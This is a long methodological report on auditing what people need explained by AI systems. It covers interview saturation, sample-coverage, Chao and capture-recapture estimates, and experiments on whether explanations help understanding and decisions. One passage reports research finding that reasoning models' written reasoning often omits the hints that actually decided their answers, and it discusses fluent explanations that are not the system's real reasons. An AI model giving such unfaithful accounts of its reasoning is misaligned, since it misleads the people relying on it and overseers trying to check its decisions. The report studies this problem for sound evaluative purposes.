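| The items that matter most to people | 10 exhaustive lists |

*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2021), a review of 23 articles, found that studies based on real interviews reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, particularly when the participants were similar and the aims narrow. An audit needs more interviews because it counts specific needs, such as wanting to know whether other lenders will see a refusal, and there are far more of these than themes.

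*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) examines finer units in five earlier health studies. Each study had 30 to 70 interviews, and its researchers had sorted the answers using between 200 and 657 codes. The first 15 to 23 interviews covered 90% of the codes, but new codes kept appearing until the last interview or close to it.

The studies that relied on codes written in advance reached saturation sooner, as did those with more structured questions. This effect can mislead an auditor who sorts each need directly into the XAI Question Bank's categories. The auditor will soon have used every category, and the interviews will then look saturated only because there are no new categories left to use.

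Asking each person for fewer items can make a list seem complete sooner while leaving more out. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, holidays or scary things. They defined saturation as the point where another person would be expected to add less than one new item. This took a median of 75 people, ranging from 15 to 194 depending on the topic. When they cut every person's list down to three items, the median fell to 16, but ten people then named only 15 fruits, compared with 51 in their full lists.

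Weller and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about finding everything and more about what matters most to people. Ten full lists contained about 95% of the items that at least a fifth of people named, while ten shortened lists contained about half of them. This is a good reason for an auditor who wants to find common needs to do ten long interviews rather than 30 short ones.

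Finding rare needs takes many more interviews than finding common ones. If one person in five has a need and would mention it, interviewing 14 randomly chosen people gives a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. The same chance takes 59 interviews if one person in 20 has the need and would mention it, and 299 if one person in 100 does. A need that rare can still be serious. For instance, only a few refused applicants will want to know whether the bank confused them with someone else, but it may be the only question they need answered.

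Some qualitative researchers object to such numbers altogether. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Clarke and Braun disagree with attempts to say how many interviews are enough for thematic analysis. Their objection seems weaker for audits, since "Who else will see my file?" is easier to count than a theme. But it still partly applies, because a coder has to decide whether two people's questions express the same need. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes an alternative to saturation called information power. On this view, a study needs fewer participants if it has a narrow aim, a specific group of people and good conversations with them. That is sensible advice for planning interviews, but an auditor can't use it afterwards to estimate how much they missed.

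### Sample coverage

Sample coverage is the estimated probability that the next need mentioned is one already recorded. If n is the number of mentions and f₁ is the number of needs mentioned exactly once, then:

sample coverage = 1 − f₁/n

We can see why this works by removing each mention from the records in turn and asking whether it would have been new. It would have been new only if nobody else mentioned the same need. This is true for a share f₁/n of the mentions, so about the same share of future mentions should be new as well.

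Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimator. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The estimator makes no assumption about how common each item is, so it suits explanation needs, whose frequencies nobody knows in advance.

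The company survey by Obaidi and colleagues, in which 188 employees described what they needed explained about their personnel software, shows how much the result can differ from the impression that a taxonomy gives. Obaidi and colleagues did not estimate sample coverage, so the calculation is only an illustration made here from their published counts. Before seeing any list, employees made 409 mentions of 327 distinct needs. The paper does not say how many needs came up only once, but the two totals set a minimum. Every other need came up at least twice, so:

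409 ≥ f₁ + 2(327 − f₁)

Therefore f₁ is at least 245, and sample coverage is at most 1 − 245/409, or about 40%. At least three in five further mentions would concern a need the survey had not recorded.

Even 40% is probably too high, because it's only possible if every repeated need came up exactly twice. One need came up 17 times in the survey, though the paper doesn't report how many of those mentions came before the list. If all of them did, sample coverage would be at most 36%. The estimate can't be lower than about 21%, since no need came up more often than that one.

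If the company had written one question for each of the 327 needs, its question set would have matched every need on record, but at most two in five of the needs employees mentioned next.

Counting categories instead of individual needs does not show this. All seven types of need in the extended taxonomy were mentioned, and only one, security and privacy, was mentioned just once. Sample coverage by category is therefore 1 − 1/409, or 99.8%, even though the survey had missed many individual needs.

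The paper's repetition rates also let us calculate the number of mentions of each type, and from that the highest possible sample coverage.

| Type of need | Mentions | Distinct needs | Sample coverage at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 145 | 95 | 69% |
| System behaviour | 85 | 70 | 35% |
| User interface | 69 | 59 | 29% |
| Interaction | 52 | 47 | 19% |
| Missing features | 51 | 49 | 8% |
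| Business | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| Security and privacy | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 409 | 327 | 40% |

Employees often needed the same domain knowledge, but two of them rarely missed the same feature. The zeros are weak evidence because they come from so few mentions.

The nine employees who gave open interviews each named many more needs, but their 103 mentions included 96 distinct needs, so sample coverage is at most 14% and many needs probably remain unmentioned.

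Such estimates are more reliable when there are more mentions. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's average squared error is, in the worst case, about 0.6 divided by the number of mentions. At worst, the typical error would be four percentage points for 409 independent mentions and 11 points for the 54 questions that clinicians asked in the hospital project.

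Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, warn that such estimates are fragile in small samples where many items appear only once, which describes most data on explanation needs. In their example, a language model answers the same question 15 times and gives six different answers, three of them only once. The estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%, close to the true value of 21% that they assumed. But if one of those three answers had appeared a second time in place of one of the repeated answers, the estimate would have dropped to 13%. Their proposed correction moves fragile estimates towards 50%, but here it raised the 20% estimate only to 20.4%.

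Testing the method on explanation needs would not be hard, because Obaidi and colleagues have published their data. Someone could calculate sample coverage from a random half of the respondents, then check how many of the other half's needs had already come up in the first half.

### A minimum for the total

Sample coverage doesn't show how many needs are missing. If 60% of future mentions would be of unrecorded needs, there could be 300 such needs or 3,000 much rarer ones. The statistician Anne Chao developed estimators that give a minimum for the total number of items, using only those that came up once or twice. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) reviews these estimators.

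Chao1 counts individual sightings, such as the number of birds of each species. Chao2 counts how many sampling units, such as traps or timed surveys, contained each species. Chao2 is the better fit for interviews if each person is treated as a trap. A need that one talkative applicant raises three times then counts as one person's need, whereas a count of mentions would make it look well established. With T people, S distinct needs, Q₁ needs from exactly one person and Q₂ needs from exactly two:

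estimated total = S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

Suppose ten refused applicants name 20 needs, eight of them mentioned by only one applicant and four by exactly two. The formula adds 0.9 × 64/8, or about seven, so there are probably at least 27 needs in all.

The formula uses the number of needs mentioned by only one person and the number mentioned by only two to estimate how many nobody mentioned. This estimate would be about right if every need were equally likely to come up. In reality some needs are much rarer than others, and more of these go unmentioned than the formula estimates. Chao proved that this can only raise the expected number of unmentioned needs above the formula's value, so the result is a minimum.

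For the company survey before the list, Q₁ is at least 245 and Q₂ is at most 82, if nobody named the same need twice. Chao2 then puts the estimated total at about 690 needs or more, over double the 327 recorded.

The true number could be far higher than the estimate. In the example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, Chao's method gives an estimate of about two unseen answers, but they had assumed 21, each with a 1% chance of coming up. The same 15 answers gave an accurate estimate of sample coverage, because many very rare items can have a modest combined probability. An auditor who wants to know how often people will ask something new should use sample coverage, which is easier to estimate well than the number of unseen needs.

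Good and another statistician, Toulmin, found a way to predict how many new items a further sample would contain. For a second sample as large as the first, the prediction is the number of items seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. For the company survey, the prediction is at least 163 new needs from asking another 188 similar employees. The company could weigh that figure against the cost of a second survey. The formula becomes unstable when the second sample is larger than the first.

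### Comparing two samples

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them, releases them, and later makes a second catch of 100. If ten fish in the second catch are marked, about a tenth of all the fish must be marked, so the lake holds about 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to things people mention. In an example from Weller and colleagues, one person lists 15 illnesses, another lists 31, and five appear on both lists. The estimated total is 15 × 31/5, or 93, although the two people named only 41 different illnesses between them.

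Chapman's version of the formula is more reliable when the overlap is small. If the samples contain n₁ and n₂ needs and share m of them:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

The company study again serves as an example, though Obaidi and colleagues did not do this calculation themselves. After participants had also seen the list, the survey had found 364 needs, the interviews 133 and the focus group 27. The paper reports that 336 needs appeared only in the survey, 105 only in the interviews and 22 only in the focus group, while 25 appeared in the survey and the interviews but not the focus group. These figures are consistent only if exactly one need came up in all three, so the survey and the interviews shared 26 needs, and the three methods found 493 different needs in all.

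Chapman's formula estimates the total number of needs as 365 × 134/27 − 1, or about 1,810. The company's 493 recorded needs are just over a quarter of that estimate. Even if all the formula's assumptions held, chance alone would give the estimate a 95% range of roughly 1,230 to 2,390.

Other pairs of methods give very different answers.

| Samples | Needs in each | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
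| Survey and interviews | 364 and 133 | 26 | 1,810 |
| Survey and focus group | 364 and 27 | 3 | 2,554 |
| Interviews and focus group | 133 and 27 | 3 | 937 |

The last two estimates each depend on three shared needs, so one more or one fewer would change them a lot. But all three totals are well above 493.

The needs people named before they saw the list would have been better to use, since the list may have prompted the same ideas in both samples. But the paper's overlap figures for that phase contradict each other. The paper reports that all 327 survey needs and all 96 interview needs were exclusive to one method, but also reports needs that the two methods shared.

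### Which way the errors push

Capture-recapture assumes that the samples are independent, that every need is equally likely to come up, that the coder matches needs correctly, and that the needs don't change between samples. None of these assumptions is quite true of explanation needs. The table shows how the estimated total is usually affected when each assumption is false.

| What goes wrong | Estimated total |
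|---|---|
| The same list or event prompts people in both samples | Too low |
| The two methods bring out different kinds of need | Too high |
| Some needs are easy to think of in both samples and others hard | Too low |
| The coder overlooks needs that the samples share | Too high |
| The coder treats different needs as the same | Too low |
| Old needs disappear and new ones appear between the samples | Too high |

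The estimate can be far too low when some needs are much more likely to come up than others. Suppose there are 100 needs. Twenty of them each have an 80% chance of coming up in a sample, and the other 80 each have a 5% chance. Two independent samples would contain about 20 needs each and share about 13. Chapman's formula would then give a total of about 30, just above the 27 already found, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that almost all the needs had been found.

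Weller and colleagues saw this happen with real lists. Based on the first two people's lists of fruits, the estimated total was 45, but the 33 people in the study named 62. Allowing for some items being more likely to come up than others can greatly change an estimate. For fabrics, it raised the estimated total from 210, under a simple model, to 753.

Matching errors matter as much here as they do for question-set coverage, because the estimate depends heavily on how many needs the survey and interviews share. If the engineer who sorted the company's needs had missed half of the matches, so that the true overlap was 52 needs, the estimated total would fall from 1,810 to about 920. If half of the 26 matches were wrong, it would rise to about 3,490.

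The other estimators have the same weakness. If a coder splits one need with two mentions into two needs with one mention each, the estimate of sample coverage will be too low and Chao's minimum too high. Chao's minimum is therefore valid only if the coder has merged needs correctly.

The company study's estimate of 1,810 needs could be too low or too high. Participants worked for the same firm and saw the same list, and some needs must have been much easier to think of than others, all of which would lower the estimate. But survey answers are short and interview answers are detailed, so the engineer may have missed some matches, which would raise it. We can't tell which effect is larger. I would not quote 1,810 as the number of needs, but I think it is a good reason to doubt that the 493 found are close to complete. Even if the engineer had found twice as many matches, the three methods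 would have found only about half of the estimated total.

### New versions and new users

Ecologists try to take both samples before animals are born, die or move away. This is not easy with software, because an update can remove old needs and create new ones overnight.

Suppose a system creates 100 needs, and a survey finds 40 of them. An update then replaces half of the 100 with new ones, and interviews find 40 of the current 100. Only about 20 of the needs from the survey still exist, so the two samples would share about eight. Chapman's formula then estimates a total of 186, although there were never more than 100 needs at once and only 150 altogether. To avoid this, an auditor should collect both samples with no update between them, or at least exclude needs about features that have changed.

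Sample coverage errs in the opposite direction, making the records look more complete than they are, because it applies only to the next mention from the same kind of person using the same system. Suppose the needs on record match 80% of what a bank's existing customers mention but only 40% of what newcomers mention. Coverage then falls to 60% once newcomers make up half of all mentions. The difference between groups may well be large, since in the household robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues, people new to robots asked noticeably different questions from those with experience.

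Reaching saturation in one group doesn't mean that another group has reached it. One of the five studies that Squire and colleagues analysed interviewed patients with two different conditions, type 2 diabetes and vulvovaginal atrophy. The researchers had to add 69% of the codes that first appeared late in that study to their codebook during the analysis, compared with 18% to 27% in the others. An auditor who expects different groups to use a system should interview each group until it reaches saturation and calculate sample coverage separately for each.

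Some needs may never come up in open interviews, however many people take part. The nine employees in the company's open interviews raised security and privacy only after they saw the list. Before that, the interviews had produced no data on the subject for the formulas, and 90 more of the same kind might have added very little.

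## Whether answering more questions helps the people who ask

People might be no better off even if an auditor identified everything they needed explained and found an answer to each question. A refused applicant may read the answers without understanding them, or understand them and still make a poor decision about whether to contest the refusal. A coverage score would not reveal either problem, so researchers have to test explanations on people.

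### Understanding

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports the best-known early experiment on types of question. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with different types of explanation, then took a test of how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust, while explanations of why it had not done something else led to poorer, though still adequate, understanding. Answer coverage would score both types the same.

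Two answers to the same question can also differ in how much they help. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares a baseline with a new method of explaining what a team of AI agents will do. Participants answered 12 prediction questions of three types ("When", "Why not" and "What"). They answered significantly more questions of each type correctly with the new explanations, which showed uncertain as well as certain conditions for a task. An auditor who recorded only whether each question had an answer could have missed this difference.

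In the user studies of Degree of Explainability, people unsurprisingly did better on quiz questions once the system's pages contained or linked to the answers. This is the clearest benefit of higher coverage. Other experiments have found no gain from adding explanations. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of how a system combines several people's preferences into one recommendation. Compared with no explanation, neither a text explanation nor a more detailed one with a graph significantly improved people's understanding of the system (p = 0.23) or their sense that they understood it.

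*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed list of questions and answers with a chat assistant that people could ask anything. The 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model, whose flaws included predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw charts of how each factor affected the model's predictions, and could use either the list or the assistant to interpret them. The researchers then took the help away and tested what people had learned.

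Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's were off by 121. Participants correctly answered 48% of the questions about the model and 33% of those about where it went wrong. Guessing would have given 20% and 17%. Participants did equally well with the list and the assistant, and made only modest use of either. The results are preliminary and the sample was small, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also had no group without help, so the gains may have come from the charts, the feedback on earlier predictions, or common sense about cycling in the wind.

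### Decisions

Explanations can make people follow a system's advice too readily, even though understanding the system should help them judge when to follow it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* reports an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. They could explore explanations covering six of the XAI Question Bank's nine categories. The three left out were Input, Output and Performance, and Performance is the category that would help most in deciding how far to trust the advice. People relied on the system too much whether they had a dashboard or a chat assistant, and using a language model for the chat made this worse. The paper suggests that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

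*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern among people checking for cyberattacks on drones. They agreed with the AI 74% of the time without explanations, 86% with a dashboard and 89% with a chat assistant, but the assistant's users were no more accurate than the dashboard's users.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (July 2026), reports a more encouraging result. Sun, Greta Warren and two colleagues ran a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Each person saw eight claims, including one that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, along with a language model's verdict on each claim and how certain the model was. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and they could open two source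 documents on the same screen.

One group read explanations of why the model had reached its verdict, another read explanations of its level of certainty, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

| | Why this verdict? | Why this certain? | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
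| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People found both kinds of explanation significantly more helpful than none, but the explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so the gap between 39% and 32% could still reflect a small one.

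Sun and the other researchers think access to the documents kept people from relying too much on the explanations. This is plausible, since participants said they noticed errors when an explanation didn't match its source. But every group had the documents, so the experiment didn't test what happens without them. A possible drawback of explanations is that people who had one were much less likely to open both documents for every claim.

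People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it changes their decisions. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compares three styles of explanation for predictions about business processes. Participants were most satisfied with rule-based explanations, but only a ranking of factors significantly changed how much they agreed with the system, lowering agreement among people using a system with low accuracy. No style changed how confident they were in their decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactual explanations came closest to improving accuracy, though there were signs that people found them harder to understand.

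These experiments mostly compare types or formats of explanation. None increased the number of questions answered, say from three to six to nine, while keeping answer quality and reading effort the same. So a bank can't use them to estimate how much its applicants would gain if it answered two more questions.

### The case against aiming for more answers

Anyone who treats coverage as a target has a reason to keep adding answers, and each answer gives people more to read. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, warn that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce mistaken ideas about a system. An explanation can do this by overwhelming people with details, leaving too much unresolved or making them embarrassed about how little they know. The same can happen if the system makes it hard to ask questions.

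*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that participants in a design study said users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence", and that too much explanation confused people under pressure. Unrequested explanations can also interrupt work, which matters more to a nurse with a full ward than to someone reading a refusal letter at home.

A long explanation can also hide the one answer a person needs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that sends a rejected applicant a list of the 100 most important factors, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. The list might count as a full answer to "Why?", but telling the applicant about the $200 would be far more useful.

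Miller's point that people expect one or two selected causes supports this argument, but experiments suggest it doesn't always hold. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysed a 2022 survey in which 698 people each read about one of six situations, such as a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. Overall, participants ranked the explanation that listed all the causes as the most understandable, useful and trustworthy. For a refused loan, however, the most popular explanations described what would have got the applicant approved, or compared her with an approved applicant.

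This is good evidence that the right amount of detail depends on the situation, but weaker evidence about what helps, because participants were imagining the decisions and comparing six explanations side by side. Some also preferred explanations that matched what they already believed. One wrote of the refused loan that "not being employed is the most critical problem". An applicant with that belief might rate an explanation highly if it mentioned employment, even if the model had never used that information.

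Explanations do not always add to people's mental load. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) describes a study of 213 people working with an algorithm that suggests which settings to try next. They reported less mental demand with explanations than without, whichever of three formats they saw, and less effort with two of the three. But the study compared phases of the same session, so practice may account for some of the drop. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested increasingly detailed explanations in breast cancer diagnosis and found that concise, clear and relevant ones had the most potential to reduce mental load.

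### Available is not the same as displayed

A defender of coverage can reply that it measures which answers people can get, and nobody has to show them all at once. A refusal letter could give the two main reasons and link to a page that answers everything else. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends this layering, and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* argues that access on demand can make explanations both simple and complete. A rarely used answer can still be valuable, since rare needs can be serious.

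This reply largely answers the objection about overload, if people can find what they need. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* points out that not everyone can say what they want to know or recognise which explanation would help. Small obstacles matter too. In earlier studies that Sun cites, only 10% to 28% of people checked the external links an AI system gave them. In the fact-checking experiment, where the documents opened on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. The task and the wording of the explanations also differed, so convenience may not explain the whole gap.

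If a bank adds five answers to page 11 of a document to complete its checklist, its coverage goes up, but its applicants may gain nothing. An auditor should therefore record how people reach each answer as well as whether it exists. Usage logs can show whether people read an answer, but they can't distinguish people who didn't need it from people who never found it. The auditor could separate the two by giving volunteers one of the questions and counting how many find the answer.

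### Fluent answers that are not the real reasons

A language model's fluent reply may address the question without giving the system's real reasons. Sun separates three qualities that a good answer needs. Plausibility means people find the answer coherent and understandable, and utility means it helps them achieve a goal, such as making a better decision. Faithfulness means it reflects how the model reached its output.

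An answer can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. An applicant who believes it might spend a year in a job she dislikes. They also describe an explanation that tells a woman to raise her income, stay longer in her job and borrow less, while the lender hides that the model would have approved her if she were a man. Even if those changes would get her approved, the explanation would still mislead her about why she was refused.

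Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful by giving it a known reason to choose an answer and checking whether it mentions that reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and current ones may do better or worse, but the test shows that a model's account of its reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues likewise conclude in their review, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), that it is unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they show. The measures of faithfulness also need checking, and part of Sun's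 thesis is a framework for testing how reliable they are.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still look wrong. One claim in the fact-checking experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The method behind the certainty explanations looks for text that influenced the model. According to one explanation for this claim, the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" in a source made the model less certain that the claim was false. But in the full sentence, those words describe what a professor did *not* say. If they did influence the model, the explanation is faithful and shows that the model misread the source. A smoother explanation that left them out would probably get higher ratings but be less useful to someone deciding whether to trust the verdict.

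The risk varies by question. An auditor can use records to check a chatbot's answers about where a lender's training data came from or how often the model is wrong. Answers to "Why did you refuse me?" are much harder to check, and that is one of the questions people most want answered. Auditors can note this difference under the scoresheet's reliability item. They could also report two totals, for example that the system replied to all nine questions but they could confirm only four answers.

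### Measuring the effect on people

Hoffman and colleagues set out several ways to test whether explanations work and updated them in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). The table shows what each could add to a coverage score.

| Measure | Who provides the data | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Researchers who did not create the explanations | Whether an answer is detailed, complete and usable |
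| Satisfaction scale | People who have used the system | Whether they feel that they understand it |
| Tests of mental models | People who have used the system | Whether they really do understand it |
| Curiosity checklist | People who have just asked for an explanation | What made them ask |
| Trust questions | Users, several times during use | Whether their trust changes as they see the system succeed and fail |
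| Performance tests | Users working with the system | Whether they make better decisions or predictions |

The goodness checklist has seven yes-or-no items, which cover whether an explanation helps the reader understand how the system works, is satisfying, has enough detail, is complete enough, helps the reader use the system, and shows how accurate and how trustworthy the system is. An auditor could apply it to each answer marked "answered" to separate useful paragraphs from token sentences. But no item covers whether the explanation is true, so a fluent but made-up explanation could pass all seven.

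The satisfaction scale has eight statements on much the same subjects, which people rate from 1 to 5 after using the system. The last is that the explanation lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to. When 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers reviewed a draft, their ratings were consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.86). But they were experts judging whether the items belonged on the scale, not users rating an explanation.

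In a second test, eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The published scale has eight items rated up to 5, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. The bad explanations were sparse or contained irrelevant details, so the test doesn't show whether a polished but false answer would score low.

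Hoffman and colleagues also recommend testing people's understanding of how the system works (their mental models), because people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems. In a prediction task, people say what the system will do in a new case, how confident they are and why. A refused applicant might predict whether the bank would approve her if she paid off half her card debt. If she still predicts wrongly after reading the bank's answer, the bank has answered her question without helping her understand. In another task, people look for mistakes in an explanation. That could reveal misreadings such as the one Xuan and colleagues observed with a single applicant's curves.

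Researchers can also ask people to explain the system in their own words and compare the result with an expert's explanation. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's account of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six statements, then suggest calculating what share of these appears in the user's version. This share is similar to a coverage score, but it measures what people have understood. They advise using more than one kind of test because, in one study, people who drew a good diagram of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. Ten to 12 representative participants may be enough, which would make such tests practical for most audits.

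On the curiosity checklist, people tick any of six reasons for wanting an explanation, such as to learn what the AI will do next, why it didn't make some other decision, or what they missed when it surprised them. This links each request to the event that prompted it, which helps in deciding when to offer an answer. But the checklist is itself a short question set. It has no option for people who wanted to know who would see their data, so it needs a space for other reasons.

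*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it. A performance test for a lender might give volunteers a set of refusal letters, half of them based on an error in the applicant's file, and ask which refusals they would contest. If a new answer led people to contest more of the mistaken refusals but no more of the correct ones, it would have helped them. If they contested fewer of both, the lender might see fewer complaints and higher satisfaction scores while more applicants accepted mistaken refusals.
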